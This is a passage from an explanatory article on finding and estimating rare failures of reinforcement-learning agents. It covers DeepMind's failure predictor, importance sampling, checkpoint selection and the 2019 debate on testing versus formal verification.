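| Replaying training failures | No failure found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Predictor, standard n | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Predictor, n ten times smaller | 23 (4–61) | 173 (57–220) |
| Predictor, n ten times larger | 3 (2–6) | 11 (7–25) |

For the typical agent, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure 198-fold in driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The smallest reductions for any agent were 65-fold in driving and 2,100-fold for the humanoid. These figures are reliable because the researchers ran 5 million random episodes and 20,000 predictor-guided ones for each agent. A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes falls about 45 times in 5 million, which is enough to estimate its failure rate to within about 30%.

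The humanoid result matters more in practice because few developers would run the 330,000 or so episodes needed, by the no-failure formula, for a 95% chance of seeing this humanoid fall. Anyone who tests a driving agent for a few thousand episodes will probably see a crash without any predictor.

These failures also differ from those in the maze study, where the agents failed nearly every time in some mazes. The search needed about 33 episodes per fall, so the humanoid kept its balance in about 97% of episodes that began from the poses ranked riskiest. An engineer who replayed one such pose a few times would probably not see a fall.

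#### The limits set by n

Testing one initial condition selected from n random draws can raise the failure rate at most n-fold, however good the predictor. The selected condition must be among the draws, and the chance that a given group of conditions appears there is at most n times its ordinary probability. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes, even a perfect predictor choosing among 1,000 poses would need about 110 episodes per fall, and the real one needed 173. With 10,000 poses, the limit is about 11 episodes and the real predictor needed 33. With 100,000 poses, the limit is close to 1 and the real predictor needed 11.

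The predictor thus came near the limit when picking the riskiest of a thousand poses, but fell further behind when it had to choose from more. It could recognize dangerous regions but was worse at finding the most dangerous pose within them. A larger n still helped in both domains, so errors in f were not yet misleading the search. The standard settings therefore understate what the method could do.

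#### Replaying old failures

Random testing is a weak baseline, so Uesato and colleagues added a second one, which reruns the initial conditions on which the agent failed during training. They began with failures of the copy of the agent that acted with the least noise, taking the most recent first. For the median humanoid, this method needed 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor.

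Replay also misses failures when an agent has learned to handle every case in its log but still fails on similar cases it has never encountered. Replay then finds no failures however long it runs, as happened with all five driving agents and one of the five humanoids. The predictor can use the same log to recognize risk in new cases. Because replay had access to the same failures, this comparison is the best evidence that the predictor learned something general about difficulty.

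#### Savings in time

Besides running episodes, the tester must spend time training the predictor and scoring the candidates. Random testing took 77 hours to find one fall of the humanoid. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it was 61 times as fast overall. In driving, where random testing needs only about 1,000 episodes, the 4.5 minutes of training the predictor also offset part of the 198-fold saving.

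The predictor cuts the number of episodes needed to find a first fall 3,100-fold but the time only 61-fold, for two reasons. The main one is the 70 minutes of training, which is needed only once. The other is that choosing the episodes takes time. At the pace of random testing, 33 episodes would take less than a minute and a half, so most of the 6 minutes presumably went into drawing and scoring some 330,000 candidate poses. An engineer who wants many failures to study saves more, because the training isn't repeated. Finding ten falls would take about 770 hours with random testing and 130 minutes with the predictor, a saving of about 355-fold. Where each episode needs a real robot and a person to pick it up, the 3,100-fold saving in episodes is the better guide.

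#### How the humanoid agents were chosen

One complication in the humanoid comparison is that the predictor had helped to choose the agents on which it was tested. The researchers wanted failures to be rare, and the last checkpoint of a training run was often not the safest, so from each run they tested the checkpoint that a predictor-guided estimate had rated the most reliable.

Selecting checkpoints this way could bias the result in either direction. Random testing takes longer on more reliable agents, which increases the apparent saving. But a checkpoint gets a good rating by seldom falling from the poses that the predictor scores as risky, which should make the later search with the predictor harder. The 3,100-fold saving strictly applies only to checkpoints selected this way. Only a very large bias could account for a saving that large, but a replication on checkpoints chosen another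 way could easily find a different number.

### How far weak and strong agents fail alike

This approach relies on the strong agent failing under much the same conditions as the weaker ones, but it may not. For example, suppose a car learns to drive faster as training goes on. Early versions spin off in tight bends, while the final version handles those but takes a gentle bend too fast after a long straight. No weaker version reached that speed, so the log contains no crashes there and the predictor ranks such tracks as safe. The search would keep testing tight bends, and if it found no crashes, the engineer might wrongly conclude that the car was safe.

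The 2018 results show that the assumption held well enough for ten agents in two simulators. Biagiola and Tonella later tested it with their own agents and version of the search. Each method proposed 100 test cases. Random testing found 1 failure on average in each of the three tasks. Picking the candidates with the highest predicted risk, as Uesato and colleagues had done, found 13 failures in parking, 5 in driving and 1 for the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella conclude that failures during training carry information about the final agent, but the gains are far smaller than those of 2018.

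Several differences help to explain this. Their random tests failed about once in 100, so even a perfect predictor could have improved on them only 100-fold. Their training logs were much shorter, with 194 to 270 failures left after they removed the early ones, and their predictor did not take the agent's stage of training as an input. They also defined failure more strictly in driving and for the humanoid, counting a test case only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs. DeepMind's humanoid fell in only about 3% of the episodes selected by the predictor, so most of its risky poses would probably not have counted. The test does show that the method does not always improve on random testing as much as it did in 2018.

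Replay did better here than at DeepMind. Rerunning the old training failures produced 31 failures in parking and 13 in driving, more than the cases picked by predicted risk. Biagiola and Tonella then trained a second set of agents under easier conditions, so that they would handle the cases in their logs better. On these agents, replay did little better than random testing, finding 1, 1 and 2 failures in the three tasks. Old failures seem to be useful for replay only until the agent has learned from them.

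*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct check. It reran thousands of cases from training logs on the finished agents, and between 2% and 10% of the outcomes changed. Because most cases pass both times, the share of old failures that persisted is more informative, and it can be estimated from the paper's counts.

| Task | Cases rerun | Old failures that failed again | Old passes that now failed |
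|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 62% | 6% |

In parking and for the humanoid, more than half of the cases that had failed during training no longer failed on the final agent. But a case that had failed during training was still about ten times as likely to fail on the final agent as one that had passed, and nearly 90 times as likely in parking. That is favourable for a method that only needs to rank cases. Some of the changes must be due to chance, because each case ran only once and the same agent can fall from a pose on one run and not on the next.

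Xu and colleagues also checked how well a plain pass-or-fail classifier trained on the logs ranked the cases. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. For the humanoid, the classifier scored 0.153 on the outcomes in the log and 0.149 on the new ones, where a random ranking would score about 0.07. Its score rose from 0.213 to 0.235 in driving and fell from 0.074 to 0.061 in parking. The classifier was nearly as accurate on the final agent as on the logs, but not very accurate on either, which suggests that the main obstacle in these tasks was predicting the outcome from the initial condition at all. It was still useful for finding failures. When the researchers used it to rank 3,000 humanoid poses and ran the top 50, they found 11.6 new failures on average, against at most 4 for random testing.

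The final agents in that study still failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of the logged cases, so they were not much stronger than the agents that had produced the logs. DeepMind's typical humanoid fell thousands of times less often than the study's agents failed. Checking such a reliable agent in the same way would be far more informative, but it would also take far more testing, because the tester would first have to find enough of its failures.

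In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) made a similar comparison on a larger scale with coding agents, which are language models that repair software by editing files and running tests. They examined how far these agents' failures depend on the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model, much like g(x) and h(θ). They scored each of 500 programming problems by how many of 16 models had failed it. Given one failed and one successful run by any of seven other models, this score ranked the failed run as riskier 92% of the time, without any information about the run itself. When exactly one of two models solved a problem, it was the weaker model about a quarter of the time, which is no more often than chance would produce if every problem ranked the models in the same order.

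A smaller experiment ran two models repeatedly to separate luck from real differences. Problem difficulty explained 53% of the variation in outcomes and run-to-run chance 42%. Only 4.6% came from particular models being better at particular problems. The factorized picture is therefore close to the truth for these agents, but they fail often. Even the best of the seven models failed on 23% of the problems. Shi and Assunção also found real exceptions, about 15 of 522 problems on which the weaker model repeatedly did better. Fifteen exceptions hardly matter when an agent fails on more than a hundred problems. But if an agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, most of its failures could be exceptions of this kind, and a predictor trained on its weaker versions would rank those cases among the safest.

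## Estimating how often an agent fails, and choosing the safest version

A failure search can find a crash or a fall, but it doesn't measure how often an agent fails, which a developer also needs to know when deciding whether the agent is fit for use. DeepMind's typical humanoid fell about once in 33 episodes when it started from poses chosen for their danger, and about once in 110,000 when it started from ordinary ones. Random testing measures the ordinary rate directly but takes hundreds of thousands of episodes. Uesato and colleagues needed fewer because they used the failure predictor, trained on weaker versions of the agent, to choose the test cases. They then corrected the failure count for this selection with importance sampling, a standard statistical technique.

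### Drawing risky cases more often and counting them less

Suppose one track in 100 is hard, and a tester builds a test in which half the tracks are hard. Hard tracks come up 50 times as often as in ordinary use, so the tester counts each crash on a hard track as 1/50 of a crash. Easy tracks make up half of the test instead of 99%, so each crash on an easy track counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 crashes. The sum of these weighted crashes, divided by the number of episodes, estimates the ordinary crash rate. This estimate is based on many more crashes than a random test of the same length would have produced.

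In general, let d(x) be the density of initial condition x under the environment distribution, and q(x) the density from which the tester draws instead. Each failure then gets the weight w(x) = d(x)/q(x), and the estimate from N episodes is

p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of w(x) over the episodes that failed.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly p. An episode drawn from q contributes w(x)f*(x) on average, where f*(x) is the true chance of failure from x. Averaging over q gives ∫ q(x) × [d(x)/q(x)] × f*(x) dx. The q cancels, leaving ∫ d(x)f*(x) dx, which is p. This requires only that q be above zero wherever the agent can fail.

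Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces importance sampling to calculations of nuclear shielding around 1950. The technique has long been considered delicate, because an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any single test. Owen (2018), in the summer-school lecture *Monte Carlo*, says that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance. The result depends heavily on the choice of q, the distribution from which samples are drawn.

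### Why the best density follows the square root of the risk

The classical answer, from the early 1950s, applies to a simulator in which the initial condition determines the outcome, so f*(x) is either 0 or 1. The best q then draws only conditions that lead to failure, in proportion to how often they normally occur. Every episode fails and has weight p, so the estimate is exact after one episode. This is impossible in practice because it requires already knowing p, but methods can try to approximate it.

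For the driving and humanoid agents, part of the randomness is hidden. The tester chooses the track or the pose, and chance during the episode still decides whether the agent fails, so the target changes. Each episode contributes w(x) if it fails and 0 if it does not. The mean square of this contribution is

M = ∫ q(x) w(x)² f*(x) dx = ∫ d(x)² f*(x) / q(x) dx,

and the variance of the estimate is (M − p²)/N. Since p is fixed, the best q is the one that makes M smallest.

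The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two functions a and b, states that ∫a² × ∫b² is at least (∫ab)². Take a = d√f*/√q and b = √q. Then ∫a² is M, ∫b² is 1 because q is a probability density, and ab is d√f*. So M can never be less than (∫ d(x)√f*(x) dx)², the square of the average of √f* over the environment distribution. The two sides are equal when a is proportional to b, which happens when

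q(x) is proportional to √f*(x) × d(x).

The square root reflects how noisy the outcomes are. Suppose two groups of tracks are equally common, but the crash probability is 4% in the first and 0.04% in the second. The tester runs episodes in each group to estimate its crash rate. A single yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of about √f*, which is 0.2 in the first group and 0.02 in the second. Crashes are 100 times as likely in the first group, but the outcomes are only 10 times as noisy, so the tester should run 10 times as many episodes there.

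If f* can only be 0 or 1, then √f* equals f* and the rule reduces to the classical one. Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, note that researchers had only recently derived the optimum for simulators with random outcomes. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, had already proved a more general version that also covers graded outcomes. The square-root rule was therefore not new in 2018, but DeepMind added a way to approximate f* for an agent that almost never fails. Chen and Choe, who worked on the reliability of wind turbines, use the first part of the test budget to learn the risk function and the rest to sample from it. The humanoid falls too rarely for that first stage to work.

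### What the square root is worth in an example

Suppose that 1% of situations are risky, with a failure probability of 0.04, and the other 99% are ordinary, with a failure probability of 0.000001. Then p is 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000401, or about one failure in 2,500 episodes. The table compares three ways that a tester who knows f* perfectly could choose the situations.

| Sampling density | Share of episodes in risky situations | Weight of a failure there | Weight of a failure in an ordinary situation | Variance per episode |
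|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment distribution (random testing) | 1% | 1 | 1 | 4.0 × 10^−4 |
| Proportional to √f* × d | 67% | 0.015 | 3 | 8.8 × 10^−6 |
| Proportional to f* × d | 99.75% | 0.010 | 401 | 4.0 × 10^−4 |

For the square-root density, the average of √f* is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00299. Its square is 8.94 × 10^−6, and subtracting p² leaves a variance of 8.78 × 10^−6. Random testing has about 46 times that variance, so it needs about 46 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. After 10,000 episodes, the typical error is about 7% of p, compared with 50% for random testing, which would produce only about four failures.

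If every situation has some chance of failure, however small, sampling in proportion to f* has exactly the same variance as random testing, even though it looks like the natural choice. When q is f*d/p, the weight is p/f*, and M is ∫ p × d(x) dx = p, just as in random testing.

Almost all of that variance comes from rare failures in ordinary situations. Such a failure would carry a weight of 401 and throw the estimate far off, but under this density one occurs only about once in 400 million episodes. Nearly every test of 10,000 episodes would contain none, and the typical error would then be about 5% of p, compared with 7% for the square-root density. The estimate would miss the contribution of ordinary situations, but that is only 0.25% of p.

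In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that variance can be a needlessly strict standard, because it penalizes a method for events that a test of realistic length will not contain. They propose judging a method by how likely its estimate is to be close to p with a moderate number of runs. They offer this as a complement to variance, and consider the older criteria safer where a tester can find all the important kinds of failure. The square root is also the more cautious choice when the predictor is imperfect, since it keeps the weights of unexpected failures small.

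### Turning the predictor into a test

The tester has only the predictor f in place of f*, and usually cannot compute the density d(x) either. Uesato and colleagues could draw a standing pose from their collection but had no formula for how probable it was. Rejection sampling solves this problem because it needs only random draws:

1. Draw an initial condition x from the environment distribution and compute f(x).
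2. Accept x with probability f(x)^α, where α is a number the tester has chosen. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent once from the accepted x. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total S.

After N episodes, the estimated failure probability is K × S/N, where K, the normalising constant, is the average of f(x)^α over the environment distribution. The accepted conditions have density f(x)^α d(x)/K, so the unknown d(x) cancels in the weight d/q, leaving K/f(x)^α.

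Finding K requires no episodes. The tester averages f(x)^α over many more initial conditions than the number of episodes used to test the agent. In the example above, with α = ½ and a perfect predictor, the tester accepts a risky situation with probability 0.2 and an ordinary one with probability 0.001. K is 0.00299, so each accepted situation takes about 334 draws. Computing f takes almost no time, so this many draws is practical, though it would be impractical if each one required an episode.

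The exponent α controls how strongly the test concentrates on cases with high predicted risk. With α = 0 the tester accepts every case, which is random testing, and α = ½ is optimal for a perfect predictor. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a larger α may work better if the predictor f overestimates the risk, and a smaller one if f underestimates it. The choice of α affects only the test's efficiency, and the estimate remains unbiased for any α and any predictor, as long as f stays above zero.

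### How many episodes an estimate took

Uesato and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a factor of three of the true failure probability. They repeated each kind of test many times to measure how often its estimates were accurate. In driving, random testing needed 11,000 episodes to be accurate 95% of the time and the guided test needed 750, a 15-fold reduction. For the humanoid, random testing needed 510,000 episodes and the guided test needed 15,000, a 34-fold reduction. The guided test also did better when the permitted factor was two or five.

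Estimating a failure probability p to within a factor of three is a modest standard. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual formula for random testing, by which a typical error of 10% takes about 100/p episodes, or 11 million for a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes. Getting within a factor of three takes only about 4.7/p episodes, because a tester who expects 4.7 falls has a 5% chance of seeing fewer than two, which would make the estimate more than three times too low. For this humanoid, 4.7/p is about 520,000 episodes, close to the measured 510,000.

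With so few failures, a longer random test is not always more accurate. If a tester expects 5.9 falls and sees two, the estimate is just above one third of p and counts as accurate. If a slightly longer test raises the expected number to 6.1, two falls give an estimate just below one third of p, which counts as inaccurate. The chance of an inaccurate estimate therefore jumps from about 2% to 6%. Uesato and colleagues observed such irregularities and attributed them to small samples.

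At the speed of the random tests, 510,000 humanoid episodes would take about 15 days on one processor. The guided test would take about 10 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. This saving is still far smaller than in failure search, where the predictor cut the number of episodes 3,100-fold, because an estimate has to cover every pose from which the agent might fall, including the many that look safe, while a search can try only the few poses the predictor ranks highest and stop at the first fall.

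To judge any estimate, the researchers needed the true failure probability, and only long random tests can measure it without relying on the predictor. They had run 5 million ordinary episodes on each agent in the failure search. For the humanoid, this left an uncertainty of about 30%, which is small compared with a factor of three.

### Picking the safest of 50 checkpoints

Developers save copies of an agent, called checkpoints, during training and must later choose one to use. Uesato and colleagues took 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent, evenly spaced between about 500,000 and 4 million training steps, and tried to identify the one that fell least often. They ran every checkpoint for the same number of episodes and picked the one with the lowest estimated failure probability. They did this first with random testing and then with the guided estimate.

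Uesato and colleagues report that selection by random testing kept choosing almost evenly among many of the candidates, whereas the guided estimate quickly eliminated the worst. Random testing could hardly separate the candidates because a reliable checkpoint seldom falls in a short test. If each checkpoint is tested for 10,000 episodes, one that falls once in 30,000 episodes has a 72% chance of recording no falls, and one that falls once in 100,000 has a 90% chance. The test then gives no basis for choosing among the checkpoints with no recorded falls.

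In the median of five runs, random testing picked a checkpoint that fell about once in 30,000 episodes, while the guided estimate picked one that fell about once in 100,000. Every guided run led to a more reliable checkpoint than any random run. The last checkpoint of training fell about once in 50,000 episodes, which is less often than the typical random selection but about twice as often as the typical guided one.

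The researchers checked these choices by running 160,000 random episodes on each checkpoint, for a total of 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time. For agents this reliable, 160,000 episodes is still a short test. A checkpoint that falls once in 50,000 episodes should fall about three times in 160,000, and one that falls once in 100,000 should fall once or twice, so chance could determine which of two good checkpoints ranks higher. Two checkpoints never fell. Uesato and colleagues cautiously assigned them a rate of one fall in 160,000 episodes, but the no-failure formula gives 95% confidence only that each falls less than once in 53,000.

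Even so, the measurements showed that reliability did not rise steadily with training, and some later checkpoints fell more often than earlier ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards are tightly bounded, the average score usually rises fairly steadily, so people tend to keep the last checkpoint or one near it. Developers who did that here would have missed safer versions of the same agent.

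Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of falls during training. An agent that falls once in 50,000 episodes would fall only five or six times in a training run of 275,000, if it were that reliable throughout. So few falls give the training algorithm little to correct. It may keep improving how high the agent holds its head while an old weakness returns and the average score barely changes. Some of the unevenness must come from the small numbers of falls. But the guided estimates used separate episodes, and the checkpoints that looked safest in them also did well in the long random tests, which suggests that the differences were partly real.

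### When the predictor overlooks a kind of failure

The estimate is unbiased even with a poor predictor, but that only means it is correct on average over many tests, and a developer usually runs one. Suppose the agent from the earlier example has a second weakness that makes it fail with probability 0.4 in 0.1% of situations. No weaker version of the agent ever failed in those situations, so the predictor assigns them the same risk as ordinary ones, 0.000001. The second weakness adds as much to the failure probability as the first, raising the true p to 0.0008.

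The tester accepts an overlooked situation with probability 0.001, the same as for an ordinary situation. In a guided test with α = ½, the agent fails in overlooked situations about once in 7,500 episodes, and each such failure has a weight of about 3. A test of 1,000 episodes therefore has an 87% chance of containing no such failures, in which case the estimate comes out near 0.0004, half the true value. In most of the remaining tests, a single overlooked failure adds 0.003, which makes the estimate more than four times too high. The estimates are still correct on average over all tests.

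From a typical test, the tester could not tell that anything was wrong. The test contains about 27 failures, all with the same small weight, and the usual calculation from their spread suggests an error of about 20%. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen however rare the failures become. They consider a normally distributed quantity X, with failures when X is at least γ or at most −kγ. The tester knows only about the failures at or above γ and draws from a normal distribution centred on γ. With a moderate number of runs, the estimate is close to the probability of those failures alone, and the measured error is misleadingly small.

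The overlooked kind of failure can even be the more common one. If failures occur above 3 and below −2, the true probability is about 0.024, but a tester who draws around 3 will almost always get an estimate near 0.00135, which is 18 times too low. Methods that adjust the sampling density as they go can also miss a kind of failure. The cross-entropy method, for example, shifts its sampling towards the failures it has already found. In Owen's example with two equally important failure regions, it moves towards one and underestimates the probability by about half.

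#### How long a test has to be

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mismatch between two distributions. Here, these are the distribution of failures in ordinary use and the distribution from which the tester draws episodes. The mismatch D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case is the average of ln(w/p) over ordinary failures, where w is an episode's importance weight and p is the probability of failure in ordinary use. The test needs roughly e^D episodes. For random testing every weight is 1, so the formula gives 1/p, as expected.

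For the agent with the overlooked weakness, e^D is only about 265, yet a test of 1,000 episodes usually misses half of the risk. D averages over both kinds of failure, so the many small weights of the familiar kind keep it low despite the large weights of the other. Chatterjee and Diaconis's full theorem allows for such variation, but for some test lengths it does not show whether the test is long enough.

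*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with an exact condition. As failures become rarer, the estimate approaches the true value if and only if the number of episodes becomes large compared with w/p for almost all the failures that would occur in ordinary use. In the example, w/p is about 19 for the familiar failures and 3,700 for the overlooked ones, so the tester needs several times 3,700 episodes.

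The condition also explains when an omission is harmless. In the first version of the example, failures in ordinary situations made up only a quarter of one percent of all failures, so a tester could ignore them. Bai and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of problems in which the most likely kind of failure increasingly outweighs the others. But a tester who doesn't know a kind of failure exists can't know how much it contributes to the total.

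### Guarding against what the predictor misses

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the danger in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, and their first answer is to prefer predictors that overestimate the risk, because overestimating does much less harm than underestimating. In the original example, if the predictor wrongly rates another 1% of situations as risky, the tester wastes episodes on them and the variance rises by about two thirds. If the predictor overlooks the second weakness, the variance is about 1.5 times that of random testing, so the tester would do better without the predictor.

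In the humanoid's predictor, the small constant b, called a pseudocount, pushes the prediction for an unfamiliar pose towards 50%, so the tester accepts such a pose with a probability of about 0.7. The pseudocount also keeps every prediction above zero, which prevents the weights from growing without limit. For example, with b = 0.01 and 32 neighbours that match perfectly and never fell, the prediction is still about 0.0003. The pseudocount helps with unfamiliar poses, but much less with a pose that resembles many harmless ones and is dangerous for a reason the network has not learned to recognize.

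A stronger safeguard is to run random testing in parallel, with one ordinary episode for every guided one. However badly the predictor fails, the ordinary half of the test is as accurate as random testing alone with half as many episodes. The tester therefore needs at most twice as many episodes as random testing to reach the same accuracy, and far fewer if the predictor is good.

The tester then has two estimates to combine. Owen warns that it is unsafe to give more weight to the one with the smaller measured variance, because the measured variance tends to be correlated with the estimate itself. For example, the guided test that missed the second weakness gave an estimate that was too low but looked very precise. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* points to *Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (2014), which develops rules for dividing runs among several unbiased estimators as results come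 in, and proves limits on the error of the combined estimate.

Hesterberg had proposed a simpler remedy, the defensive mixture. The tester draws a fixed share λ of the cases from the environment distribution and the rest from the risky density, and calculates every weight from the combined density. Because the combined density is never less than λ times the environment density, no weight can exceed 1/λ. For rare failures, the variance is then at most about 1/λ times that of random testing. With λ = ½, this is the same factor of two as in parallel testing, but the mixture gives a single estimate, so the tester does not have to choose between two.

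For the original agent, a half-and-half mixture reduces the saving from 46-fold to about 31-fold, a moderate loss in return for the protection. For the agent with the overlooked weakness, the mixture lowers the variance from 1.5 times that of random testing to about 0.8 times, but the weakness remains hard to find. A mixed test of 1,000 episodes still has a 77% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 11,000 episodes, compared with 7,500 for random testing alone.

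## What DeepMind concluded in 2019, and the dispute over what search can establish

A guided test can miss a whole kind of failure without giving any sign of it. In March 2019 Kohli and colleagues set out a research programme that combined the testing in the two studies of agents with training methods that make failures less likely and mathematical proofs that rule some of them out. Researchers still disagree about how much a search for failures can establish by itself.

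### Testing, training and proof in one programme

Kohli and colleagues used "bug" as programmers do, to mean any behaviour that breaks the specification, which states what the system is supposed to do. "The car never touches a wall" is a specification. Another might require a classifier to give the same answer when a picture changes slightly, or a model's predictions to obey the laws of physics. Ordinary evaluation checks only a limited set of the inputs that a specification covers.

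Both studies of agents belong to the testing part of the programme. Kohli and colleagues call the two methods complementary and see them as a small part of a growing range of possible searches.

A search may miss the worst input, so testing tends to make a system look more consistent with its specification than it is. A system trained only on the failures that one search finds may also learn to withstand that search and little else. DeepMind therefore also developed training methods that do not rely on a particular search. They track boundaries that enclose a whole set of inputs as it passes through the network. This gives a limit on how badly the network can violate the specification on any of those inputs, and training then tightens the limit. On two standard collections of small images, this method lowered the error rate that DeepMind could prove no attacker would exceed.

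The third part is formal verification, which tries to prove that a finished network meets its specification. Kohli and colleagues describe their method as "sound but incomplete". A proof guarantees that the network meets the specification, but a network may still meet it when the method finds no proof, because the calculated limit may be too loose. A search can miss failures, but any failure it finds is real. Using both methods gives a range for the number of failures. If an attack fools a classifier on 300 of 1,000 pictures, and a proof shows that 550 others are safe, then between 300 and 450 pictures are vulnerable.

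Kohli and colleagues compare adversarial testing to red-teaming, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses in software. But they also count failures that arise without an attacker, such as those in the mazes, which a developer who considered only malicious attacks would have had no reason to look for.

For future work, Kohli and colleagues wanted AI to help with testing and verification, so that these methods would improve along with the systems they check. They also called for public testing tools and for ways of learning specifications from human feedback, because correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely.

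### Kohli's case that robustness is ordinary machine learning

In his June 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli argued that safety work makes it possible to build and use the technology at all, and he rejected some people's view that such work holds back progress. Wiblin compared this to building a bridge, where the builders don't leave the job of keeping it from falling down to separate specialists, and Kohli agreed.

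Kohli argued that training examples describe the desired behaviour only partly, because they show the right output for only some inputs. Generalization means that the system also does what its designers meant on the remaining inputs, and researchers have studied it since the field began. An agent that gets lost in a nearly empty maze has failed to generalize. In his view, everyone who works on machine learning is therefore already working on robustness, whether or not they call it safety. He added that a high score on a data set shows only that a system has solved the data set, which may be a long way from solving the problem.

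The history of software made Kohli fairly optimistic. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, yet engineers have built good tools that answer the question for many programs. Operating systems also crash far less often than in the 1980s and 1990s, after decades of work on testing and verification. Kohli thought neural networks might even be easier to analyse in one respect, because they are built from simple, similar units, while an ordinary program mixes many kinds of operation.

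The comparison with software works best where someone can write the specification. A traffic-light controller must never show green in two crossing directions at once, and an engineer can check that rule. Nobody has a comparable rule for an assistant that is supposed to help with anything. Kohli acknowledged this difficulty, saying it is unclear what language people should use to specify what they want from a system that can solve any problem. He considered this one of the few problems specific to the long-term safety of very powerful systems, and thought most of the others were basically the same as those of current systems.

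In practice the two communities were further apart than this suggests. Rohin Shah wrote a weekly newsletter about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, he listed adversarial examples and assured autonomy, the study of autonomous systems with safety guarantees, among the relevant areas he had barely touched on because he had not been following them.

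### What a clean search is worth, compared with a proof

The case against relying on tests was already familiar by 2019. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that finding n harmful inputs shows that at least n exist, but guaranteeing security requires knowing that there are at most n. They also cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

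This is true of the number of harmful inputs, but random testing can put an upper limit on the failure probability through the no-failure formula if the agent meets the same distribution of situations in use as in testing. An attacker breaks that condition by choosing the inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot were writing about attackers, and they accept that testing on natural inputs is sufficient for traditional applications.

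A guided search that finds no failures doesn't provide even this statistical limit, because it rarely tries situations that the failure predictor wrongly rates as safe. The result is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any defect that existed. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a serious defect. Finding no failures lowers that probability to about 9% if the search would detect such a defect 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if it would detect it 20% of the time.

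The engineer can estimate this detection rate by running the search on agents with known failures. DeepMind's comparison with 5 million random episodes per agent served a similar purpose. But a good result on known failures is little evidence that the search would detect a kind of failure that none of those agents had.

A proof would avoid the problem, but in 2017 few were available. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." The earliest verification system they describe handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. A later one could analyse classifiers of large photographs, but it assumed, among other things, that only some of the units mattered for each picture. It could miss an attack that used the other units. These systems also checked only small regions around particular inputs, and nobody can list in advance every picture a classifier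 will be given.

Kohli and colleagues agreed in 2019 that verification did not scale easily to modern networks. Verifying an agent is harder still, because each action affects what the agent observes next. The humanoid acts up to 1,000 times in an episode, and a proof would have to bound every position its body might reach. If the bounds became 1% too wide at each step and these errors compounded, the bounds would be about 21,000 times too wide by the end. They would then include many falls that could never happen, so the proof would fail even for a perfectly stable agent.

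The humanoid also falls occasionally, so nobody can prove that it never will. A useful theorem would instead have to put an upper bound on its probability of failure. That would require a mathematical description of the environment distribution and of the chance events during an episode. If the simulator differs from the real world, a theorem about the simulator is no more reliable in the real world than a simulated test.

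Engineers can sometimes get a useful guarantee by proving something simpler. For example, a small program could override the agent that drives a car and brake whenever a stationary obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. This rule is simple enough to verify. However, the proof assumes that the sensors measure distance correctly, and it doesn't cover an obstacle that suddenly appears 10 metres ahead.

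The term *formal verification* also covers much more ambitious proposals. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, discusses requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. The speaker compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified software. The obstacle in the DNA example is that people don't know enough biology to write a specification, and a faster proof program would not change that. Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that, in general, people can verify only what they can specify, and he considered specification the more critical problem.

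### Whether very unlikely failures matter

Demanding that a system never fail can be unreasonable. If a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers that distance in about 0.14 seconds, and no driver could stop in time. A search that can place pedestrians anywhere will soon find this case, but it is no evidence of how well the agent drives. The tester has to limit the search to situations that a good agent could handle, as DeepMind did by using standing poses from which another agent had not fallen.

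According to Shah (2018) in *Alignment Newsletter #28*, Justin Gilmer, George Dahl and colleagues argued that many of the attacks used to justify research on adversarial examples were unrealistic. For instance, researchers often assumed that an attacker could make only invisible changes to a picture, when a real attacker can often submit any picture. Gilmer and colleagues also warned that a defence that reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs may make a system less secure overall, because ordinary inputs are much more common.

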